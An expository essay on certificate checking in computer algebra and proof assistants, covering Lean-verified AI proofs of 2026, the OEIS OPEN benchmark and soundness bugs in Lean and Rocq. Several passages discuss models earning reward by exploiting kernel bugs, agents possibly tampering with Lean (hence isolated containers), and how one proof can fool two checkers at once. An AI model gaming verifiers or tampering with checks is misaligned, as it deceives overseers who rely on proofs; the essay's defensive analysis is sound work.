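In *A Sceptic's Approach to Combining HOL and Maple*, Harrison and Théry check every answer from Maple. Maple can search for an answer by any method, and HOL then proves the answer correct without relying on how Maple found it. Harrison and Théry relate this to the complexity class NP, which contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a certificate that a computer can check quickly, even if finding the certificate may take very long.

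Factorising is the simplest example. Trial division finds a factor of 8051 by testing the primes 2, 3, 5 and so on until it reaches the 23rd, 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. With numbers hundreds of digits long, the multiplication is still easy, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors on an ordinary computer.

The product doesn't show that 83 and 97 are prime. "83 has no smaller factor other than 1" is a universal claim, but it too has a short certificate, the number 2. When divided by 83, 2² leaves the remainder 4, 2⁴¹ leaves 82, and 2⁸² leaves 1. Because 82 = 2 × 41, this means the first 82 powers of 2 all leave different remainders. Only 82 nonzero remainders are possible, so every number from 1 to 82 appears. Since 83 is odd, a power of 2 shares no factor with it other than 1, and neither does the remainder, so no number from 2 to 82 divides 83.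 The proof also relies on 41 being prime, which has a smaller certificate of the same kind.

Certificates for inequalities often consist of squares. It isn't obvious that x² − 2xy + 2y² − 2y + 1 is never negative, but it equals (x − y)² + (y − 1)², and squares are never negative. In Lean, with its mathematical library Mathlib, the whole proof is

```lean
example (x y : ℝ) :
    0 ≤ x^2 - 2*x*y + 2*y^2 - 2*y + 1 := by
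  have h : x^2 - 2*x*y + 2*y^2 - 2*y + 1
      = (x - y)^2 + (y - 1)^2 := by ring
  rw [h]
  positivity
```

The tactic `ring` proves the identity by multiplying out, `rw` replaces the polynomial with the squares, and `positivity` finishes the proof. If an algebra system had supplied the wrong squares, `ring` would fail.

*IneqAgent* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how a program finds such squares. The program writes the polynomial in terms of an unknown matrix and uses a numerical solver to find entries that rule out negative values. The solver works with rounded decimals, so it might return 0.9999998 where the identity needs 1. The example polynomial is exactly 0 at x = y = 1, so even a tiny error there could invalidate the proof. The program therefore converts the entries to exact fractions, corrects them until the identity holds exactly, and checks the result before generating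 a Lean proof.

The same method works for inequalities that hold only under conditions. To show that x(1 − x) is nonnegative when x and 1 − x are, one can write it as (1 − x)² · x + x² · (1 − x), where each term is a square times something nonnegative. If the search for such an expression fails, the inequality may still be true. Theodore Motzkin's polynomial x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1 is never negative, but it is not a sum of squares of polynomials.

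For integrals, the certificate is the antiderivative. Finding one may require elaborate algorithms, but it can be checked by differentiating, which follows fixed rules. The derivative of −1/x is 1/x², so −1/x is an antiderivative of 1/x², and the area under 1/x² from 1 to 2 is −1/2 − (−1) = 1/2. But the same calculation from −1 to 1 gives −2, even though the function is always positive and the true area is infinite. The derivative check holds only for x ≠ 0, so the checker must also confirm that the interval doesn't contain 0.

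Mathematica gave the complex number 0.88 + 1.17i for the integral of √((2t)² + (4 − 3t²)²) from 0 to 2, although the integrand is real and positive. Lichtblau says that the program found an antiderivative, overlooked a singularity on the path and subtracted the values at the ends. The developers changed a later version to leave this integral unevaluated, but the change also stopped the program from evaluating closely related integrals that it had computed correctly, such as the one from 0 to 1. With a separate checker, the algebra system could keep attempting all of these integrals, and the checker would reject the wrong answers.

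SAT solvers can also supply certificates. If a formula can be true, the certificate is a list of values that make it true. If it can't, the solver has to give a derivation of a contradiction. For example, no choice of p and q satisfies all four of these conditions:

p or q; p or not q; not p or q; not p or not q.

The first two together imply p, the last two imply not p, and a checker can confirm each step. For large formulas, the derivation is often far shorter than a list of all possible values, but for some families of formulas, every derivation of this simple kind is exponentially long. Harrison's *Combination and certification of proof tools* (2013) also surveys certificates for several other areas, including linear arithmetic and polynomial equations over the real and complex numbers.

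### When the claim is that nothing is missing

If an algebra system returns 2 and 3 as the solutions of x² − 5x + 6 = 0, we can check both by substitution. That doesn't show that there is no third solution, but here the factorisation (x − 2)(x − 3) does, since a product is zero only if one of its factors is.

Systems of polynomial equations have certificates for this too. Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Tactics for Polynomial Reasoning in Lean 4*, give an example that amounts to showing that x = 0 and xy = 1 have no common solution. The certificate is the identity

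1 = y · x + 1 · (1 − xy).

If both equations held, the right side would be 0, and so 1 would equal 0. Another of their examples, x + y = 0 and xy = 1, does have solutions. An algebra system can replace the pair with x + y = 0 and y² + 1 = 0, which is easier because the second equation contains only y. Two identities show that nothing was lost or added:

y² + 1 = y(x + y) − (xy − 1)

xy − 1 = y(x + y) − (y² + 1)

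The old pair and the new pair therefore have the same solutions. In each solution, y is i or −i and x is −y, so there are no real solutions. The new pair, x + y and y² + 1, is a Gröbner basis, a standard form that makes many questions about polynomial equations easy to answer.

Answers to differential equations are harder to check, because substitution can confirm each solution without showing that the list is complete. For example, x · y′ + y = 0 has the solutions y = C/x for any constant C. For positive x, we can prove that there are no others: the derivative of x · y is x · y′ + y, which is 0, so x · y is constant. If x may also be negative, the list is incomplete, because a solution can have different constants on either side of 0. The formula C/x doesn't specify the domain, so someone has to supply it and then prove that the formula covers every solution there.

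Rowney, Ahuja and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *DSLean* when they connected Lean to SageMath. SageMath returns a general solution without a certificate that it is complete, and Lean's library has few of the theorems needed to prove completeness. Their tactic therefore adds an axiom stating that SageMath's answer is correct, and tells the user it has done so. If the answer is wrong, Lean will have accepted a false theorem. The axiom serves as the kind of label Sarma and Hay wanted, although it gives no degree of confidence.

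### Current links with Lean

Links like this go back more than twenty years. Shen and colleagues list earlier ones between Coq and Maple, between HOL Light and several computation engines, and between Lean 3 and Mathematica. Their own link sends polynomials from Lean to SageMath or SymPy, a free library for algebra. The external program does the heavy computation and returns the multipliers for identities like those above. Lean then rebuilds the polynomials in a form suited to calculation and checks the identities. To verify a Gröbner basis, Lean runs a standard test, Buchberger's criterion, and separately proves that the new polynomials generate the same set as the original ones. The second check is needed because a Gröbner basis for some other problem would also pass the first. So far the link covers only rational coefficients and one way of ordering the terms.

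Rowney and colleagues aim to make such links easier to write. Their framework takes a list of matching expressions in Lean and the other program's language and uses it to translate in both directions. One tactic built on it, which gets its certificates from the algebra system Macaulay2, needed a fifth as much code as an earlier version. Another translates proofs from Gappa, a tool for bounding numerical expressions. Apart from the SageMath tactic for differential equations, these tactics produce proofs that Lean checks in full and that other people can reuse without installing the external programs.

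Certificates can become very large. *Improved bounds for universal convex covers of unit arcs* (2026) concerns convex shapes that can cover every curve of length 1. Its search programs may use rounded arithmetic, but they output exact fractions, which Lean's kernel checks. One of its two bounds needed 24,287 generated Lean files and the other needed 1,636. When such a check is too slow for the kernel, Lean can run it as compiled code instead. *A Lean 4 Framework for the Radii Polynomial Method* (2026) does this for one of its certificates, so the reliability of that check also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime.

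### Language models that use algebra tools

In several recent systems, a language model controls the algebra tools. In *MechGeo* (2026), an AI agent proves theorems of plane geometry in Lean. In coordinates, many such theorems say that if some polynomials are all zero, then so is another. When Lean's own tactics aren't enough, the agent uses SymPy or the program Singular to find the multipliers in a polynomial identity that proves the theorem, then turns that identity into a Lean proof. If the theorem looks false, the agent tries to prove its negation with a counterexample.

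He and colleagues measured how much the algebra contributes. In their agent, IneqAgent, a language model proposes intermediate steps, algebra programs search for certificates, and Lean checks the complete proof. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model, IneqAgent solved 175 of 186 inequality problems taken from competitions, research papers and the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. Maple alone solved 47, without checked proofs.

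The large gap between these numbers is mostly due to the language model. The same model solved 168 with feedback from Lean, but without the algebra programs or IneqAgent's search through possible steps.

| Version of the agent | Problems solved (of 186) | Average model cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Language model and Lean | 168 | 4.67 cents |
| With algebra programs | 170 | 2.85 cents |
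| With step search | 170 | 2.23 cents |
| With both | 175 | 1.36 cents |

A difference of two problems could easily be chance. The savings are clearer, but the costs exclude computing time for the algebra and for Lean, and each version's average covers only the problems it solved. He and colleagues also compared IneqAgent with an ordinary coding agent with access to Lean, using four different models. With no limit on cost, IneqAgent solved more problems with one model, the same number with another and fewer with the other two. With a limit of 5 cents per problem, it did better with all four.

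The algebra mattered more on research problems. IneqAgent found an exact sum-of-squares certificate for the Holens–Djokovic (4,4) inequality, which concerns permanents of 4 × 4 matrices. The permanent of a matrix is computed like the determinant, but with plus signs throughout. A 2021 paper had claimed that the inequality was false, and He et al. trace that claim to an error at the endpoint of an interval.

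These results bear out part of what Sarma and Hay expected in 2017. Computer algebra is still used, more general AI systems now use it too, and researchers have built the links to proof assistants that Sarma and Hay asked for. They were also right that the design of the question-answering systems of the time would change. But they thought curated, structured data could replace much of the language processing in those systems. Instead, researchers developed language models that do mathematics themselves. In He and colleagues' test, the language model contributed most and Maple alone did poorly, so the language model is now the mathematical component that most needs checking.

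The danger they described is still untested, since none of these experiments was designed to detect an AI exploiting errors in its tools on purpose. Where Lean checks a certificate, knowing about a bug in Maple does not help an AI, because a wrong factor or a wrong square fails the check. An AI could still exploit a bug if it gives people Maple's output directly or relies on an axiom that SageMath is correct.

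## AI systems that write formal proofs

A language model can use a proof assistant such as Lean to correct its own work. The model writes a proof of a formal statement, and Lean either accepts it or returns an error message with the goals that are still open. The model uses the message to revise its proof and tries again, until Lean accepts a proof or the model reaches a preset limit.

Suppose the statement is that n + n = 2n for every natural number n, and the model first writes

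```lean
theorem two_copies (n : Nat) : n + n = 2 * n := by
  rfl
```

The tactic `rfl` proves an equation by computing both sides and comparing the results. It would work for 2 + 2 = 4, but here n is unknown, so the computation gets stuck and Lean returns an error. If the model replaces `rfl` with `omega`, a tactic for simple arithmetic with whole numbers, Lean accepts the proof.

Some systems submit one tactic at a time and search through the possible continuations. Others write the whole proof and then repair the lines that fail. A model can also submit a sketch that states the intermediate claims and uses `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, in place of their proofs. Lean checks that the theorem follows from these claims, and the model then tries to prove them one by one.

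Developers also use the checker in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. If the reward depends on Lean accepting the proof, nobody has to grade the attempts, and a persuasive but wrong argument earns nothing. But a model could also earn the reward by exploiting a bug in Lean, such as the one described in Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), which let an invalid proof pass.

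### AlphaProof and its successors

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof made this kind of training widely known in 2024. It practised on millions of mathematical problems that a language model had translated into Lean. The translations didn't have to be faithful, because a mistranslated problem was still something to prove or disprove. When a problem was too hard, AlphaProof could generate many variants of it and train on those first.

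At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, people translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the six, and a second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they reached silver-medal standard, but they took up to three days on a problem, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. DeepMind published AlphaProof's method in *Nature* in November 2025.

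Other systems were soon used on harder problems. According to Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam competition for undergraduates during the contest. By January 2026, people working with AI had also solved some open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

Later in 2026, dozens of Anthropic's Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. The theorem states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Mathematicians have had a proof since the 1990s, but the agents had to supply every step. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that they wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has led a project to formalise the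 same theorem since 2024, compiled the code himself, but he thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

### OEIS Open

*OEIS OPEN* (Adamczewski, 2026) measured how often these systems fail, which announcements of single successes don't show. It tested models on 492 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. A team at Google DeepMind had selected the conjectures and translated them into Lean with help from its Gemini models. Each model tested got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $50, and could prove either the conjecture or its negation.

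Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the 492, or 30%. GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. The DeepMind team had reported resolving 44 with AlphaProof Nexus, a much more elaborate system in which many copies of a model improve a shared pool of proof sketches. Adamczewski's agent was just a model in a loop with a command line, a text editor and a tool for checking its remaining budget. This comparison doesn't prove the simple design is better, because AlphaProof Nexus used a model released two to three months before GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

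One of the refuted conjectures is easy to state. Write π(x) for the number of primes up to x, and count the pairs of positive whole numbers k and m for which

n = π(k(k + 1)) + π(m(m + 1)/2).

In 2015 Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured that exactly one such pair exists only when n is 1, 4 or 6. A model found a counterexample at n = 51,156, where the only pair is k = 16 and m = 1,119. There are 58 primes up to 272 and 51,098 up to 626,640, which add up to 51,156. To show that no other pair works, the Lean proof limits k and m to a finite range and then counts every case. This attempt cost $41, while the average for a resolved conjecture was between $6 and $10, depending on the model.

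Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 of a random sample of 100 conjectures with a budget of $200 per conjecture. The success rate rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. Access to 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference.

The agents could run any command in their own environment, so they could have tampered with Lean itself. Adamczewski therefore split each attempt across three isolated containers without network access:

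1. The agent works in the first, and only its Lean source text leaves it.
2. A clean copy of Lean compiles the text in the second. This step needs its own container because a Lean file can run arbitrary code while it compiles.
3. In the third, a program called SafeVerify compares the result with a separate copy of the statement, runs every part through a fresh kernel and rejects any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones.

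Adamczewski checked all of Opus 4.8's submissions again with a second program, Comparator. It rejected the solutions to five conjectures with defective formal statements and accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had run out of resources checking, so the total fell from 147 to 144.

The success rate applies to fairly obscure problems. The DeepMind team excluded famous ones, Sun alone proposed 37% of the conjectures, and 47% have no links or references in their database entries. Adamczewski also expects that some of the formal statements don't match the original conjectures and that these are easier to resolve, which would inflate the success rate.

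### The Navier–Stokes release

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f, with ∇ · u = 0,

where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f an outside force. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which they call a blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. A proof of any one of four statements would count as a solution:

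| Statement | Claim | Space |
|---|---|---|
| A | Without an outside force, every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth | Unbounded |
| B | The same | Repeating periodically |
| C | For some smooth start and smooth force, no smooth flow lasts forever | Unbounded |
| D | The same | Repeating periodically |

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof of statements C and D of the problem. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force creates a vortex that shrinks, stretches and speeds up while the fluid's energy stays finite.

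It is easy to find a force that produces a blowup if the force itself may become infinite. One can choose almost any velocity that blows up and solve the equation for f:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p − ν∆u.

The hard part is to choose u so that the terms on the right become infinite but cancel so precisely that f stays smooth.

OpenAI began work on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. It gave different versions of the open problems to separate groups of AI agents, all running an unreleased model. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a blowup for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result and passed the most useful ideas from group to group. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after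 the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (word fragments). At OpenAI's public prices, that many tokens would cost $6–10 million, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside guess that the computing itself cost OpenAI about $1 million.

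#### Who had the idea

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working towards the same result for about a year, with help from Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They extended a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed for irregular forces. On 15 August they proved that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force, and checked the proof in Lean. They published it the day before OpenAI's announcement.

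Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI learned of their progress and then adopted their method. OpenAI says it later realised the rumour was about the two mathematicians, but neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before publication. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs, while Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says its Euler proof used a totally different one.

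The pair had kept their drafts in Codex, which also raises the question of whether OpenAI's models were trained on them. OpenAI at first said it was unlikely but possible that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts, including through training, according to the Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

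They also disagree about what OpenAI offered before publication. Buckmaster says he could have joined OpenAI's paper if he had dropped Alpöge, a condition that Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, attributes to OpenAI's rivalry with Alpöge's employer. OpenAI says it offered to publish at the same time and to recognise the pair's priority. Lean cannot settle these disagreements, because a formal proof does not record where its ideas came from.

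#### The state of the review

The Lean code compiled as expected, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that mathematicians seemed to agree the result was correct. On 11 September the Clay Institute stated that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its own review would be "deliberately unhurried". Its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

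Several mathematicians told NPR that they found the 166-page paper almost unreadable. In October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), from a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, showed that the Lean proof is not a faithful translation of the written proof. In Lemma 8.6, for example, the written proof claims a stronger estimate than the Lean proof establishes, so the Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the written one is correct.

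The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen nevertheless believes the Lean code solves the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs. By December 2026, the theorem was widely accepted because of the Lean proof, but the paper's argument had no such support.

Statements C and D also do not settle what happens without an outside force, which is the version of the problem most people have in mind. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a blowup in that case too. They had not yet released a file of numerical data that one key step depends on, so nobody else could fully check the claim.

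### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the nontrivial zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. It implies that the formula for estimating the number of primes up to a given size has the smallest possible error. In August an unreleased version of Claude had proved that more than 66% of the zeros lie on the line, up from a previous record of about 42%.

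Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. Two separate tools had also confirmed that its theorem exactly matched Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, whose wording experts had already examined. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

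The communities could work this quickly because nobody had to follow the argument. Alpöge admits that he doesn't fully understand the parts Claude worked out. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, in the Hindustan Times, quotes Brian Conrad of Stanford University calling it "completely outrageous" to release a proof in that state. It also reports that Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defends Alpöge and thinks mathematicians can now begin to work out why the hypothesis is true.

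Outsiders can use a proof checker only if they have the proof. In October OpenAI announced that a model had proved part of another Millennium problem, on Yang–Mills theory in physics, but the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decided what to do with it.

### What formalisation used to cost

Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated in *The challenge of computer mathematics* (2005) that one page of an undergraduate textbook takes about a working week, or 40 hours, to formalise. At that rate, formalising OpenAI's 166 pages would take one person 6,640 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. Cook (2026) supposes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that a page of research takes 20 times as long as a textbook page. That would raise the total to 132,800 hours, nearly 8,000 times the 17 hours that GPT-6 Astra took.

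The factor of 20 is a guess, and the two figures measure different things. Barendregt and Wiedijk counted hours of labour, whereas the 17 hours are elapsed time, during which any number of agents may have worked in parallel. The number of pages is also only a rough guide to the amount of work, since the Lean proof departs from the paper. The estimates of $6–10 million are based on the tokens spent on finding the proof, so they don't show how much work the formalisation took. Still, even by the lower estimate of 6,640 hours, the formalisation was about 390 times faster than a single expert would have been. Few mathematicians used to attempt formalisation for new research because it was so slow, but a formal proof can now be ready before anyone has read the paper.

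### Checking arguments written in ordinary language

Most of what language models write is not mathematics, and much of it contains reasoning that people would like to check. Several systems translate this reasoning into logic and pass it to an SMT solver. VeriCoT, which Feng, Weir and colleagues published in 2025, works through a model's written argument one step at a time:

1. A language model translates the step into a logical formula.
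2. It identifies the premises the step depends on, which may come from a source document, from earlier steps or from common knowledge.
3. The solver tests whether the premises could all be true while the step is false. If they couldn't, the step follows.

Suppose a company's rules allow parental leave after 12 months of continuous employment, and a model argues that Dana can take leave because she joined 14 months ago. The translation might be

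months ≥ 12 → leave; months = 14; therefore leave.

The solver finds no way to make the first two true and the last one false, so it accepts the step. But the translation omits the word "continuous". If Dana left for half of that time and then came back, the conclusion is wrong, even though the solver worked correctly.

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on logic puzzles, legal questions and biomedical questions. Arguments that passed its check were more likely to end in the right answer, so passing is evidence that an answer is right but does not prove it. VeriCoT also relies on a language model to judge whether the premises are acceptable.

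Amazon sells a related service, Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written rules. The rules need to be translated into formal logic only once, and people can inspect and correct the translation before use. A language model still has to translate each question and answer. Amazon advertises an accuracy of up to 99%, which is its own best-case figure.

Researchers at Amazon describe a similar method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025), which translates the same text several times and checks whether the translations are logically equivalent. In their tests the method had a soundness above 99%, meaning it almost never declared an invalid claim valid. Comparing translations catches random errors, but if the model mistranslates a sentence the same way each time, the translations will agree and still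 be wrong.

An error rate of 1% may be acceptable for questions about parental leave, but errors add up over a long argument. If each step of a 50-step argument had an independent 1% chance of being mistranslated, about 40% of such arguments would contain at least one mistranslation. An adversary would raise that rate by choosing sentences that the translator is likely to misread. Lean's kernel avoids this problem when the proof is already in Lean, because only the statement has to be translated. The Navier–Stokes paper demonstrates that the problem returns when the check has to cover an argument in English.

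### A correct proof from an untrustworthy system

When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, they ran the checkers on an exported file that contained only the proof, in case the source code contained something malicious. Adamczewski's three containers serve the same purpose. Both precautions keep the verdict from depending on whether Claude had done anything wrong, and neither implies that it had.

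A proof checker's verdict is poor evidence about the character of the system that wrote the proof. Lean would accept a valid proof from the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, just as it would from a harmless program. A long record of accepted proofs shows that a model is good at finding proofs, and perhaps that its developers trained it well for that task, but not how it behaves when it answers a medical question, manages a server or writes code that nobody has specified formally. The model may have learned to deceive people in those tasks, and training that rewards only accepted proofs would not have corrected this.

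Even a model used only for mathematics usually produces more than the proof. It may also summarize the proof in English, claim that the result is new or recommend what to do with it, and the kernel checks none of these. A reader who trusts the summary because Lean accepted the proof is still relying on the model.

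## Whether the proof checker can be trusted

A kernel is a program, so it can contain mistakes. A soundness bug is an error in a kernel that lets it accept a proof of a false statement. Mathematicians who write honest proofs seldom run into one, because triggering it usually takes a very odd definition. An AI that earns rewards for accepted proofs might produce such a definition. In the summer of 2026, people working with AI models found several soundness bugs in Lean within two months.

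### How one false theorem proves everything

Suppose a kernel has accepted proofs of both A and "not A", and let B be any other statement. "A or B" follows from A. But "not A" rules out A, so B must hold. The same argument works whether B is Goldbach's conjecture, its negation, or the claim that some program is safe.

In Lean, a contradiction gives a proof of `False`, a proposition that should have no proof. Every other theorem then takes one line:

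```lean
theorem anything (P : Prop) (h : False) : P := h.elim
```

An attacker can put any statement in place of `P` and the bogus proof of `False` in place of `h`. This is why people who report a soundness bug usually try to reduce it to a short proof of `False`.

Proofs written in good faith remain correct, since they don't use the bug. Once the developers have repaired the kernel, anyone can run the old proofs through it again. Rechecking the whole of Mathlib takes about 34 minutes of processor time, according to Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests checkers for Lean. But rechecking can't undo a decision that someone has already based on a false theorem. This is a serious problem if someone switched on a system because of the theorem, though it matters little for a journal article.

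### The record in Rocq and Lean

Paulson admits in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, and that for all he knows a monstrous new one will turn up tomorrow.

The developers of Rocq (formerly Coq) keep a public list of its critical bugs. The version that came with Coq 8.20, *critical-bugs.md*, is 811 lines long. Its entries record which releases had the error, who found it, and whether it also affected coqchk, a separate program for rechecking compiled proofs. In *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues put the average at one critical bug a year. They consider the underlying theory very reliable. The bugs come from the implementation, which has to be fast and therefore relies on many unwritten assumptions that later code changes can break.

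Two errors that became public in 2026 concern recursion. In Rocq, as in Lean, a proof by induction is a function that calls itself, with the proof for n + 1 using the proof for n. This is legitimate only if each call works on something smaller, so that the calls eventually end. A proof for n that calls itself on n is circular and would "prove" anything. The guard checker in Rocq's kernel is supposed to reject such functions.

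VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* describes a gap in the guard checker. When several functions called one another, one part of the checker looked only at the calls each function made to itself. VulnCheck credits Jonathan Brossard and Tristan Stérin. Stérin founded the collaboration behind the Coq proof of the fifth busy beaver value and looked for soundness bugs with the help of AI in early 2026. The second error also involves recursive functions. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72705 rocq* (2026), the Linux distribution Fedora opened a report on it in August and closed it in October, with Rocq 9.3.0. Both reports treat the errors as security vulnerabilities of medium severity. That category fits a checker whose input comes from someone who might be trying to get a false proof accepted, though a mathematician may find it odd.

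On 22 July, Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 to repair a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to Lean's release notes for 4.32.1 (2026), an attacker could use the bug only through a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Version 4.32.2 followed six days later, after the false Collatz disproof. In August, according to the notes for 4.33.1 (2026), the kernel began to reject a class of irregular type definitions that could previously escape detection in places it didn't check. Version 4.34.0 followed on 14 September. Its release notes (2026) begin with kernel repairs for three soundness issues that AI models had exposed by deliberately trying to break the kernel. The developers also added defensive checks.

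Most of these errors had probably been in Lean's kernel for some time, and people found them because searching had become easier, so the discoveries don't show that the kernel had become worse. But searching had also become easier for anyone who would keep such errors secret.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture has been open for nearly a century, and extensive testing has found no exception.

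On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The proof had no gaps marked `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. So did nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust by Chris Bailey, who wrote the guide to kernels under the name ammkrn. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a small proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour, and Joachim Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, gives these dates. The corrected version, 4.32.2, came out the same day Gopinathan reported the bug.

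Two unrelated errors, one in Lean's kernel and one in nanoda, had let the proof through. Lean users can define inductive types, which are types of data defined by listing the ways to build them. For some complicated definitions, the kernel first constructs a simpler auxiliary definition and checks that instead. One part of the original could be lost in this step, and the kernel then never checked it. Although nanoda did check that part, it failed to verify a type name in one kind of expression. In Kumar's proof, the part that Lean's kernel missed contained an expression of this kind, which nanoda wrongly accepted.

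De Moura stresses that this was a programming error in the kernel, not a flaw in Lean's logic. An ordinary user couldn't have triggered it by accident, because the part of Lean that reads source text catches the faulty expression. To trigger it, someone had to write a program that passed the definition directly to the kernel.

The version of nanoda was also out of date. Jeremy Chen had reported the error in it, which was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof on the day Kumar published it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner guesses that both errors surfaced in the same month because models strong enough to find them had just become available.

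A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of the official code.

The disproof of a famous conjecture gets a lot of attention, and most mathematicians would have suspected a mistake before they believed it. If the same trick had proved a routine lemma about a file server's memory, nobody would have had a reason to check it again.

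### What a second checker adds

The obvious remedy is to use several checkers and believe only what all of them accept. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts 1% of bad proofs, and their errors are independent. Then both accept

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 0.01% of bad proofs, a hundredfold improvement. The calculation has two weaknesses.

The first is that errors need not be independent. The general formula is

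P(both accept) = P(first accepts) × P(second accepts, given that the first does).

If each checker fails in 1% of cases, and the second fails in half of the cases where the first does, both fail together in 0.5% of cases. That is fifty times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent. A port like lean4lean can agree almost completely with the original in the parts it copied. So can a fork, such as the experimental checker in Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, which began as a copy of nanoda's code.

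Even separately written programs tend to fail in the same places. By late November 2026 the Arena listed 36 checkers, some of them variants of one another, in languages including Haskell, COBOL and TeX. It runs each checker on 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel, nanoda and several others rejected all 97, while nine accepted between one and six. Among those nine, nanoclo accepted two and lazylean accepted three. If their errors were independent, we would expect them to share 97 × 2/97 × 3/97, or about 0.06, but lazylean accepted both of the proofs that nanoclo did. These two proofs are closely related, so the overlap may reflect a single misunderstanding shared by both programmers. The tests are also deliberately aimed at the hard parts of Lean's type theory, though an attacker would target those parts too.

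The second weakness is that an adversary will look for a proof that fools both checkers instead of submitting bad proofs at random. Security then depends on whether such a proof exists and how much work it takes to find. With blind guessing, the 1% figure means about 100 attempts on average to fool one checker and 10,000 to fool both, so the second checker still helps a lot. But an adversary who can study the checkers separately, and then put both tricks into one proof, needs about 100 attempts for each, which add up to 200 instead of multiplying to 10,000.

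Lean's notes for 4.32.2 (2026) warn that, because of the nature of the kernel's error, one proof could exploit it together with an unrelated error in another checker. Kumar's proof did this. Not every pair of errors combines so easily, but in the Collatz case the place that the kernel ignored could hold whatever the other checker got wrong.

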